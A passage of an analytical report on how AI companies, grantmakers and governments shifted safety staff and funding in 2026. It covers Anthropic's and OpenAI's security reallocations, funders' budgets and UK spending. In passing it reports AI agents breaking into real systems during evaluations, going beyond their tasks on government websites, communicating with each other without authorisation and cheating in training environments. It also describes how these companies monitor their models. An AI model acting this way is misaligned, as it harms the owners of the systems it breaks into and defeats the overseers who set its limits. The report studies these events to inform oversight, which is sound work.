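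These multipliers assumed that most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away, so they give far too little weight to immediate work on a risk that is already causing incidents. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, and recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for an early arrival. He also warns people who already work on AI risk against planning only for that case. Founding a research field or training students looks like a poor investment over three years but can be among the most valuable work over ten. Robert Wiblin, summarising a conversation with Ord in August 2026, reports that Ord gives governments the same advice, to hedge against early AI while building institutions and technical approaches that may take many years.

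His distinction is still useful for a reallocation that takes months. An organisation that suspects a shift towards cyber can immediately teach its engineers basic security, build general tools for testing models and ask a few people to plan the new work. Most of this will be useful even if the suspicion is wrong. The organisation can wait for better evidence before choosing which specific attacks to defend against, provided the defence won't take too long to build.

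### When each speed wins

Moving almost everyone at once is best when delay does much more harm than moving. In the partial-adjustment model, if c is only a tenth of a, the organisation should close 92% of the gap in the first period. Security engineers who move from testing models for cyber misuse to containing AI agents are probably close to this case, because most of their skills still apply. A single large move is also best when the gap is already large and most of the harm from moving is the same however many people move.

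A gradual move is best when the cost rises steeply with the number of people who move together and the gap does moderate harm in the meantime. If c is 100 times a, the best fraction to move is only about 10% per period. A biologist who has to learn computer security from scratch may be closer to this case, and hiring a security specialist could be quicker than retraining the biologist at either speed. A gradual move should still start immediately and aim for the allocation the organisation expects to need once the newcomers are fully trained.

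If the gap is small, its cause is likely to fade, or each move needs an expensive reorganisation, the organisation should leave people where they are and keep measuring. It should decide beforehand how large a gap would justify a reorganisation, because a gap that grows in small steps may never look urgent.

Waiting for more evidence is best only when a test could change the decision, the result will arrive soon, and acting on a false alarm would waste more than the delay. The organisation should write down the date it expects the result. If that date passes without a clear answer, it should make the moves that are easiest to undo instead of waiting longer.

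## Carrying out the move inside an AI company

Once a company has chosen a new allocation and how fast to reach it, its managers must decide who moves, for how long, who will manage them and what work they will drop. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved large numbers of people into security in 2026. These cases are unusually relevant, but most of what is known about them comes from the companies, and neither has explained everything.

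### The choices, in order

The company should first decide whether the move is temporary, to clear a backlog, or permanent, to handle work that keeps arriving. Suppose a company has 600 known security flaws, finds 20 new ones a week, and has a security team that fixes 20 a week. If the company lends the team 30 engineers who each fix two a week, the backlog falls by 60 a week, and the engineers can go back after ten weeks.

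If better hacking models reveal 50 new flaws a week, clearing the backlog takes 20 weeks. Once the borrowed engineers leave, the backlog grows by 30 flaws a week and returns to 600 after another 20 weeks. This company needs 15 more permanent security engineers, even if the temporary move goes well.

Next, the company has to decide whether the people who move will join one team that covers every harm class or work as specialists inside the teams that build and run the models. If the move is temporary, the company can usually keep the same reporting lines and avoid a reorganisation.

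Before anyone leaves, each harm class that is losing staff needs a floor, a minimum investment that it keeps whatever happens to the others. Suppose maintaining the biological filters takes 60 hours a week, which two people could manage. But if a specialist must always be on call, and nobody should be on call more than one week in four, the floor is four people. The FBI's experience suggests that managers should check how many hours these people actually spend on biology.

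A temporary move also needs exit criteria, conditions set in advance that a reassigned team must meet before it returns to its former work. These should describe a result, because a team can work for three months without making anything safer. For example, the team might return once it has fixed and retested every urgent flaw and no new one has stayed open for more than a week in the past month. Someone who gains nothing from the team's return should judge whether it has met the criteria. The company should also decide who will maintain the new defences after the team leaves.

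Managers then have to say which work will stop. If they add new duties without removing old ones, staff will choose what to drop. They will probably drop whatever nobody has asked about lately, which could be routine maintenance of safeguards against an older risk.

Finally, the company should set a date to review the risk estimates and decide whether to extend the move, end it or make it permanent. It should keep to that date even if some teams haven't met their exit criteria. Some criteria turn out to be impossible to meet, and without a review the people who moved could be stuck on those teams indefinitely.

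### Anthropic's move into security

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and this effort took precedence over other work where necessary. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published at the end of August, explained that the team had concluded the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older security methods couldn't handle.

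Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers rotated out of pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning (later training by trial and error) to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. If the engineers stayed for three months on average, product development lost about 38 person-years of work.

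These people came from outside safety work, so Anthropic was mostly increasing its safety investment rather than moving it from one harm class to another. Much of what they did, such as protecting model weights, was shared work. Product engineers were also a sensible choice because they already knew many of the company's systems, so their pivot penalty was probably small.

Anthropic moved these people in April, as Nolan (2026) correctly reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. That was more than three months before the company knew that its models had broken into real systems. It therefore acted on a forecast, which makes the move a rare public example of a company making a disruptive adjustment early. Some press coverage made the move look like a reaction to the break-ins, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training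 after Claude took unauthorized actions* described the reassignment without its date, in a story about what the company had changed after those incidents.

Each team had strict exit criteria, and most teams had met theirs by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the criteria or say how long the remaining teams took, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the criteria were.

Anthropic carried out another reallocation in April without moving many people. It had been producing reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules from which a model learns, faster than it could check them. Automated tools flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one. For about a month, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments in use. The people who had built the environments tested and repaired them, while other teams rebuilt the underlying software and the review process.

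The freeze helped with the backlog because it stopped new environments from arriving and freed the people who understood the old ones. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated each only after someone had fixed it. Because the criteria were applied to each environment separately, one difficult case didn't hold up the rest. But the system still relied on people's judgement, and Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

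Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. To test the idea, it trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model behaved worse than several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that flawed environments can do harm, but it probably overstates the benefit of the April clean-up, because without it Anthropic's models would have trained on the flawed environments mixed in with many more sound ones.

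The security effort had a serious gap, however. Anthropic later said that it had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Its earliest known break-in dates from January, so teams were meeting their exit criteria while a months-old incident remained unnoticed. Meeting the criteria showed only that a team had finished the work managers assigned, which might not have been the right work.

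In Anthropic's defence, the April effort was mainly meant to protect its own systems, and Anthropic says weaknesses in those systems did not contribute to the incidents it disclosed in July. But the company could have started by listing every place where its most capable models run with the fewest restrictions. Cyber evaluations by outside partners would have been near the top of that list, because testers switch off safeguards to see what a model can do.

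After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training. Some environments still needed human review, and others needed a better monitoring tool. Anthropic restarted in stages so that it didn't have to delay everything until the slowest safeguard was ready.

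### What Anthropic postponed

The security effort also took resources from other safety work and delayed the first phase of Anthropic's experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September. On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the goals of that phase. It had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, and another prototype that checks whether a given set of model weights produced an output.

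The first prototype was narrower than it might have been. Anthropic said it had not focused on matching physical security, "in favor of other work". On the same day, it added the physical security of data centres to its broader security programme, which it aims to finish by July 2027. It did not say which other work it meant, so the April effort may or may not have been the reason. Either way, counting only the delay of four and a half months would leave out the prototype's narrower scope.

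Postponing the research may also have been a bigger loss than it seemed in May. Anthropic doubted then that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future. Long-range research is tempting to postpone in an emergency because nobody suffers immediately, but its value is especially hard to judge in advance.

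Anthropic ended another piece of safety work, a routine check of a sample of its training data against the principles it wants Claude to follow, because the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later re-run also found nothing. Ending routine checks like this is a good way to free people's time, and an occasional re-run takes little work.

It is harder to defend retiring the whole alignment goal, which included this check, before a replacement was ready. Anthropic still works on alignment and assesses its models for it, but its list of dated goals no longer includes one specifically for alignment, at a time when loss of control is a growing concern. Anthropic describes its public goals as a "forcing function" that helps departments coordinate. If that is true, work without such a goal is more likely to lose staff when managers need people for something urgent.

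### OpenAI's security sprint

Accounts of OpenAI's move disagree about its size. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story from November 2026, reports that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security in August. That figure comes from one unnamed person. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* says only that a quarter of the company's developers were supposed to spend part of their working hours on security flaws.

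OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the company's security "sprint", a short period of concentrated work involving more than 250 people from security, research and the group that builds products. OpenAI does not say whether these people include the quarter that Reuters reported, or how much of their time they gave. Over one month, 250 people would provide about 21 person-years of work if they worked full-time, but only about four if they each gave one day a week.

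Anthropic had acted on a forecast, but OpenAI's urgency came largely from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the lessons of the attack made the security work already under way more urgent.

OpenAI told staff that the sprint took precedence over everything except critical business operations. This instruction makes clear what stops but doesn't explicitly protect other safety work. If a manager decided that updating biological filters was not a critical business operation, the people who do it could join the sprint. The FBI's similarly broad instruction about terrorism drew away more agents than planned. OpenAI has not reported a similar problem, but a floor for each harm class would be a simple way to prevent one.

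OpenAI began the sprint before it had a complete list of its systems and their owners. Teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, so starting early was worthwhile. But the extra people and AI tools also produced many findings that had to be sorted. OpenAI identified 37% of them as duplicates, and at one point it stopped sending flaws to teams until it had improved how it removed duplicates.

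At first, staff also had to work out which team was responsible for each flaw. OpenAI compiled records of who owned what, and teams eventually accepted 90.6% of the assignments. A company could compile such records before an emergency with little effort.

OpenAI also found that some fixes engineers had added to the code were not running throughout its systems. An exit criterion that counted fixes as soon as they were in the code would have released teams too early. The company should therefore count a flaw as fixed only after someone has tested the fix where it is in use.

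OpenAI has since been turning the sprint into a continuous process in which AI agents do much of the routine work. On 2 November, it announced plans for another sprint, this time with researchers from the security company Cathedral. Repeated sprints make sense if each one tests something new, or if a much better hacking model has just become available. But if each sprint clears the same kind of backlog, the company needs more permanent staff or better automation, as does the company with 50 new flaws a week.

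### Pausing training

Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused some research uses of its most advanced models, then decided project by project what could restart. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

A pause doesn't automatically increase safety investment, because engineers could spend the time on products. OpenAI says it used its two-week pause to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. A pause can even slow safety work, since safety researchers also need to run models. OpenAI therefore prioritized moving safety and alignment projects to its newly secured systems, while many other projects stayed paused. Any company that restarts work in stages can do the same with few extra resources.

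Some of the new safeguards take up computing power permanently. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference it monitors (running a model, during training or afterwards). If a company has 100 units of computing power and monitored inference uses 40, the monitoring takes about 8 more. This overhead grows automatically as the company uses its models more, so nobody has to argue for a bigger monitoring budget each year. But it leaves less computing power for other safety work, such as tests for biological misuse.

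The monitoring also requires staff. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Each team therefore needs someone on call who knows enough to decide whether to stop the activity, which raises its minimum staffing.

In late September, OpenAI paused training of its newest models again. Its agents had acted unpredictably and gone beyond their assigned tasks on US government websites, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ*. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. This is a vague exit criterion, because people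 inside the company could disagree about whether they had met it and outsiders couldn't check.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar criticism after the summer pauses. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also thought companies should use the extra time to add serious preventive controls, which he said still seemed to be missing. A single company can't set the industry's pace, but it can write down in advance what would make it pause, what it would do while paused, and what evidence it would need before restarting.

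### One safety team or several

In mid-August 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* added that OpenAI had linked the change to its preparations to sell shares to the public.

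OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the same statement to another outlet. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when Constantin added the denial on 18 August.

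Both accounts describe specialists who lead separate harm classes, and they disagree mainly about whether those specialists still form one team. The division wasn't entirely new. In 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said several teams already shared the preparedness work, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group, whose leader would change each year.

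A central team makes it easier to compare harm classes. The leader of a cyber team knows what two more engineers could achieve there, but has little reason to say that biology needs them more. Someone responsible for both can weigh one against the other and move people without negotiating between departments. Constantin is most concerned that, after the reported change, no single team has the whole picture.

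Central teams are also better placed to catch problems that cross boundaries. If an AI agent hacks a computer without being told to, the cyber specialists and the alignment researchers may each treat it as the other group's problem. The three areas in OpenAI's statement match the categories it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. Loss of control is not one of them, although OpenAI's alignment researchers presumably cover much of it.

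The best argument for divided teams is that specialists can work alongside the people who build the models. A biologist on the team that trains the filters can get a mistake fixed the same afternoon, whereas a biologist on a central team may have to write a report and hope someone acts on it. Specialists also need colleagues who understand their field, which a central team with one or two experts in each risk may not provide.

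Supporters of divided teams could add that a company can abolish a central team with a single decision. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams within about two years. Removing specialists from a dozen teams takes longer and meets resistance from more managers, but it is also much harder to notice.

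The events of 2026 don't settle the matter. One OpenAI team saw unauthorised communication between agents in late May, but nobody escalated it. Critics of divided teams would expect such a failure, but this one happened two months before the reported break-up of the Preparedness team. Having a central team evidently wasn't enough to get the warning to someone who would act on it.

A large company can reasonably place specialists in the teams where they can change the most, while a small central group compares the risks, checks the floors and has the authority to move people. A company with only twenty or thirty safety staff should probably keep them together, because dividing them could leave every group too small to cover illness and on-call duty.

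OpenAI's structure, as its spokesperson described it, could work this way if Jain can move staff and computing power among the three areas. If each leader has a fixed budget and she only receives their reports, OpenAI will find it hard to reallocate when the risks change. The timing may have made any reorganisation harder. ETV Bharat, citing the Financial Times, reports that safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the ethics chief and the chief futurist had recently left. Adnkronos reports that Dylan Scandinaro, the head of the Preparedness team, was moving to work on AI that improves itself.

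### How a move goes wrong

A move can fail even when the company has identified the right risk. The table lists four common ways this happens, each with a sign managers can look for and a possible remedy.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People work on the right class of harm but in the wrong place | Incidents come from systems that are on nobody's work list | List every place where capable models run, including at outside partners |
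| A temporary move never ends | Review dates pass without a decision, or managers keep adding exit criteria | Make the jobs that are still needed permanent and send everyone else back |
| A harm class loses its owner | Nobody can name the person who would respond to an alarm tonight | Give one person responsibility, with enough staff to meet the floor |
| A reorganisation leaves the work unchanged | People spend their hours, and the company its computing power, much as before | Change people's assignments, not only their titles and managers |

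Managers may not see that safety work is in the wrong place until they look for signs of it. Anthropic could not have found the gap in its April effort by comparing known incidents with where people were working, because it didn't yet know about the incidents. It would have had to search records from places nobody was watching. A company could do this by checking a random sample of records from every kind of model use each month, including the kinds it considers safe.

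A temporary move can become permanent without anyone deciding it should. The borrowed engineers become experts, their new team starts to depend on them, and other people take over their old jobs. This can be a good outcome, but the company should choose it deliberately. One simple rule is that managers may extend a temporary move once and must then end it or create permanent posts. Otherwise the engineers remain on loan for years, and neither team can plan around them.

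An abandoned harm class is especially hard to spot while its old defences still work. The company can test for this with an unannounced drill, such as reporting that a biological filter has stopped blocking a certain kind of request and timing how long the report takes to reach someone who can fix the filter. If the report goes through four teams and nobody accepts it, the class has no owner, even if the organisation chart lists one.

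Managers should compare the work done before and after a reorganisation to detect one that changes nothing. Suppose a company announces that it has moved 20 people to work on loss of control, but 15 of them were already doing so under another title. At 40 hours a week each, their combined time on it rises from 600 hours to 800, equivalent to adding 5 people, not 20. The company can make the same comparison for computing power and the number of tests it completes. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism over its Preparedness team by publishing these figures for each harm class from before and after July.

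## Moving the money of grantmakers and governments

Anthropic could reassign 150 engineers because it employed them. A foundation funds other organisations, usually through grants of one to three years, and those organisations hire staff and sign leases because they expect the money. If the foundation ends a biology grant, the biologists won't move into security engineering. Some will find another funder, and some will leave the field.

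Governments have more money than grantmakers but less freedom to move it. They plan budgets a year or more ahead, and the director of a government institute can't drop one class of harm for another if ministers or the law have assigned it to the institute. The director would first need the ministers' agreement or a change in the law.

Suppose a foundation spends $90 million a year through three-year grants, a third of which end each year. Only $30 million is free in any one year. Moving $15 million to cyber would take half of that, and the whole cut would fall on organisations whose grants were ending, even if they did better work than organisations with two years left.

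Reallocating money is much easier when a budget is growing. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest grantmaker in AI safety. Its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The increase made up more than half of the 2025 total, and Coefficient Giving could direct it anywhere without cutting what it already supported.

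### Tools for changing direction

A foundation whose budget isn't growing can leave some money uncommitted so that it can respond to a new risk without stopping existing work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, does something similar. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to funders, around 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants outside the fund's main rounds. Together they have about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme started. Any of them who spots a new risk early can act without persuading a committee, but because they decide separately, they could also all fund the same fashionable topic.

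A reserve helps only if the funder can spend it quickly. A typical grant from Coefficient Giving now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute he is setting up. Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May 2026 and had announced no winners by 1 November, according to Manifund. Quick approval means that fewer people check each grant, so it suits renewals and small first grants better than a $100 million grant to a new organisation.

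Shorter grants free money sooner. If every grant lasted one year, the foundation in the example could redirect all $90 million every year, but its grantees would struggle to hire good people for jobs that might end in twelve months. Staged grants are often a better compromise. For a three-year, $3 million grant, the foundation could promise $1 million now and the rest once the grantee has hired a team and built a working test. The conditions should concern only the grantee's own work, because if the second payment also depends on whether cyber is still the foundation's main worry next year, the grantee in effect has a one-year grant.

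When a funder leaves an area, it can give notice and make an exit grant, a last payment that lets people finish or hand over their work. An organisation that spends $2 million a year might get six months' notice and a final $1 million to complete its experiments, publish its data and help its staff find jobs. Two small funding programmes did something similar in 2026. Manifund reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, set aside about $2.8 million, mostly for people who had already applied, and about $0.9 million to start a successor. In September, Coefficient Giving handed its career grants to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, along with money to support them.

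Some handovers are unplanned. Leading AI companies and several philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Meridian Institute, which ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Forum, an industry body, has managed the fund directly since then.

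Grantees can protect themselves by having several funders. The research non-profit FAR.AI reported more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. But funders with different names may share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Manifund reports that Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. If he changed his mind about a class of harm, a grantee could lose funding from both at once.

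A funder can start work that nobody is doing by publishing an open call. Coefficient Giving's call on AI governance, *Request for Proposals*, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Another, described in Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), set aside $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. A call shows that money is available, but Myers found at the NIH that scientists mostly apply for topics close to their own. Applicants in the first round may therefore propose their old projects with a new introduction. Reading applications also takes time. One small fund listed by Manifund received 581 applications for $1 million and funded 33.

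Governments have similar tools for small changes. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) has said it will move some research money between financial years, take money from programmes that underspend and put less into work that isn't delivering. Larger changes usually need a new budget or mandate.

### What the funding totals can show

No reliable total exists for AI safety funding by harm class. The broadest count is Manifund's table of 13 funders, whose rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. The table leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety work and most government money. Some rows overlap because one funder gives to another, and several of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses. The $100 million for Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, covers everything it plans to give, including grants outside AI safety.

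The funders' own figures are better, but only some separate biology from the rest. For SFF, the best breakdown is an outside analysis, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which sorts 89 organisations based on their websites.

| Funder and year | AI safety | Biosecurity | Who counted, and what | How shared work was treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168m | $30m | Coefficient Giving, commitments | Not explained |
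| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351m | $65m | As above | Not explained |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | On track for over $1bn | Over $150m by September | As above | Not explained |
| SFF, 2025 | $29.4m | $2.6m | *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, recommended grants | Midpoint of a low and a high estimate |

The SFF analysis handles shared work more openly than the others. Its low estimate for AI, $28.2 million, includes only organisations that work mainly or only on AI. Its high estimate, $30.6 million, adds the full grants of organisations that also do other work. The estimates are close because few grantees worked in both areas, so one person's judgement about them hardly affects the result.

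Figures from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, are the most useful for judging whether money moved. It gave AI safety 5.6 times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. Both budgets roughly doubled and biosecurity kept about 15% of the combined total, so the funder did not take money from biosecurity as concern about other risks grew. The 2026 figures show a similar pattern, though one is a forecast for the full year and the other covers about eight months.

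Money committed in one year may be spent over several. Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If Coefficient Giving counts such grants in full when it makes them, the work they fund will grow more slowly than the committed totals.

Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 was $351 million, but its public grants database gives different totals. Manifund found $324 million there in the fund for AI, or $409 million with a second fund for global catastrophic risks. For 2026, the two funds listed only $287 million by mid-autumn, partly because some of the largest grants were missing. Older entries also change, as Coefficient Giving adds grants late or gives them new dates.

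Coefficient Giving's AI total combines spending on cyber misuse and loss of control, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has not published enough to show how much it spends on each. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that the foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, after giving away about $7.6 million in 2024. Much of the $1 billion is for health and jobs.

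The foundation's safety-related programme is called AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biology, cyber, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. He didn't say how much each area would get, and according to Manifund, the foundation hadn't published a list of the grants by 1 November.

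The UK AI Security Institute's grants partly show how it divides funding by topic. Its Alignment Project has more than £27 million and typically awards £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Its Challenge Fund has £5 million for topics such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems, and awards up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The roughly fivefold difference is not a reliable measure of how the institute ranks loss of control against misuse, because more than a fifth of the alignment money came from OpenAI and the institute does much of its work on misuse with its own staff.

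### From "Safety" to "Security" in the UK

That institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. When the government launched it in November 2023, its stated goal was to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms, according to eWeek. The UK government's announcement of the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would still study chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

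Ten days later, Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, explained the change to the chair of the parliamentary committee for science. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. That answers the complaint that the government had abandoned the subject, but he didn't promise in the letter that anyone would test the most advanced models for bias before release, which the institute was well placed to do. He also wrote that the country could not ignore risks from the models themselves, so loss of control stayed within the mandate, even though the new name suggests a focus on human attackers.

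It is hard to tell whether much money or many staff moved. The announcement gave no budget or headcount for the new team, and Kyle claimed that the institute's work "won't change". DSIT later published a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, which it said was enough to maintain current operations. These figures cover the whole institute, so they wouldn't show a shift from one team to another.

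Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was more worried about how the UK institute would do its new job. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, warned that superficial checks in the name of security could get AI systems approved for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluations kept separate from industry partnerships. The government had announced the UK institute's new name on the same day as an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

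Since then, the institute has published demanding tests of hacking and biological risk, including results that contradicted its own forecasts. This is some evidence against the charge that its checks are superficial, but its independence is still in question. OpenAI later gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, and Business Today quotes the company's assurance that the money doesn't influence which projects win funding. A grant for outside research is also less of a conflict than a payment for testing would be, but it still gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with a company it evaluates.

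The institute's later work suggests that the change was narrower than the name implied. The institute lost one part of its remit, gained a crime team, and later built a large fund for alignment research. A public body's grants and tests are better evidence of what it is doing about a class of harm than its title is.

### US biodefence after the anthrax letters

A much larger change happened in the United States after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001. NIH funding for biodefence research grew from roughly $50 million in the 2001 financial year to more than $1.5 billion two years later. Most of the money went through the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, NIAID.

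In March 2005, more than 750 microbiologists argued in an open letter in *Science*, organised by Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, that the NIH had shifted effort from problems that mattered a great deal for public health to ones that mattered little. They compared the number of grants before and after 2001. NIAID grants for a short list of bacteria that might serve as weapons, such as those that cause anthrax and plague, had risen from 33 to 497. Grants from the NIH's main microbiology panels had fallen by 27% for other disease-causing microbes and by 41% for the harmless or common microbes that scientists use to study basic biology.

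Elias Zerhouni, the director of the NIH, and Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, rejected this. They said that Congress had added the biodefence money without taking it from other research, and that the work would also help against natural infections.

Both sides could be right about the facts. Tuberculosis research can shrink without anyone cutting its budget if microbiologists apply for anthrax grants instead. New money protects old budgets, but it doesn't create experienced researchers and can draw them away from work that is still needed. The microbiologists' count can't show how much of the fall happened this way, since grants also go up and down for other reasons.

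Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues reported in 2010 that research on anthrax and Ebola had gained papers, authors and collaborations after 2002, but that each paper cost about two to five times as much research money as before. The new security laws they were studying had made this research more cumbersome, so the higher cost doesn't prove that funding had grown beyond what the field could use.

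The US Government Accountability Office warned in 2009 that high-containment laboratories had multiplied and that no single agency was responsible for tracking their number or combined risk. The warning mattered because the FBI had blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a scientist at one of the US Army's own biodefence laboratories, although a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from. Paying more people to handle dangerous material can add to the risk the money is meant to reduce. In AI safety, the closest equivalent is paying more outside groups to run powerful hacking models with their safeguards off.

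### How funders responded in 2026

A great deal of new money followed the hacking and loss-of-control incidents of 2026, but the incidents did not cause all of it. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone, the month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In its post, it gave other reasons for growing. It thought powerful AI may arrive sooner than it had expected, and it wanted organisations to be ready to use a possible wave of donations. Large grants also take time to approve, so work on some of the August grants probably began before the attack.

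Some grants are connected to the incidents. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Coefficient Giving mentioned this when it announced the $70 million for Redwood. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), published five days earlier, put Redwood's grant at $36 million, but the funder's own figure is the better one to use for its new commitment.

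SFF announced a prize of $5–20 million for AI companies that start inspecting each other's security, including the risk that models escape their test environments. This is a clever use of outside money, because a foundation can't fix a company's systems itself. Ortutay (2026) reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that industry critics blame many of the incidents on the companies' security lapses. If they are right, inspections might prevent similar incidents that more alignment research would not.

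New funders also arrived. In September, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund whose topics include loss of control, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, according to Manifund. The data company Mercor offered $5 million for research on problems such as misalignment and models escaping their test environments.

The British government responded in its October Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) give the sums below.

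| New UK spending | Sum | Main harm class |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Biological misuse, and natural outbreaks |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Several |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in national computer systems | £70m | Cyber misuse |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | Cyber misuse |
| National Agentic Security Unit, for incidents with rogue AI agents | £40m | Loss of control |

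The first four items total £415 million, the same amount that *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the industry association techUK, counts as AI security spending. Professional Security also mentions £154 million for cyber defences without specifying whether that sum includes the two cyber items in the table, so the cyber total could be higher.

Britain gave biology the largest single sum in its new AI risk funding, even though hacking and rogue agents dominated the news that year. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the announcement alongside the companies' security incidents. The announcement came two days after governments and companies had taken websites offline because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a common programming language.

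The extra £120 million also shows how quickly a multi-year plan can go out of date. A year earlier, DSIT had expected to give the institute £60 million a year until 2030. The Treasury didn't say in its announcement how many years the new money covers. If it were spread evenly over the last three years of that plan, the yearly budget would rise to £100 million.

### Did funders leave when others arrived?

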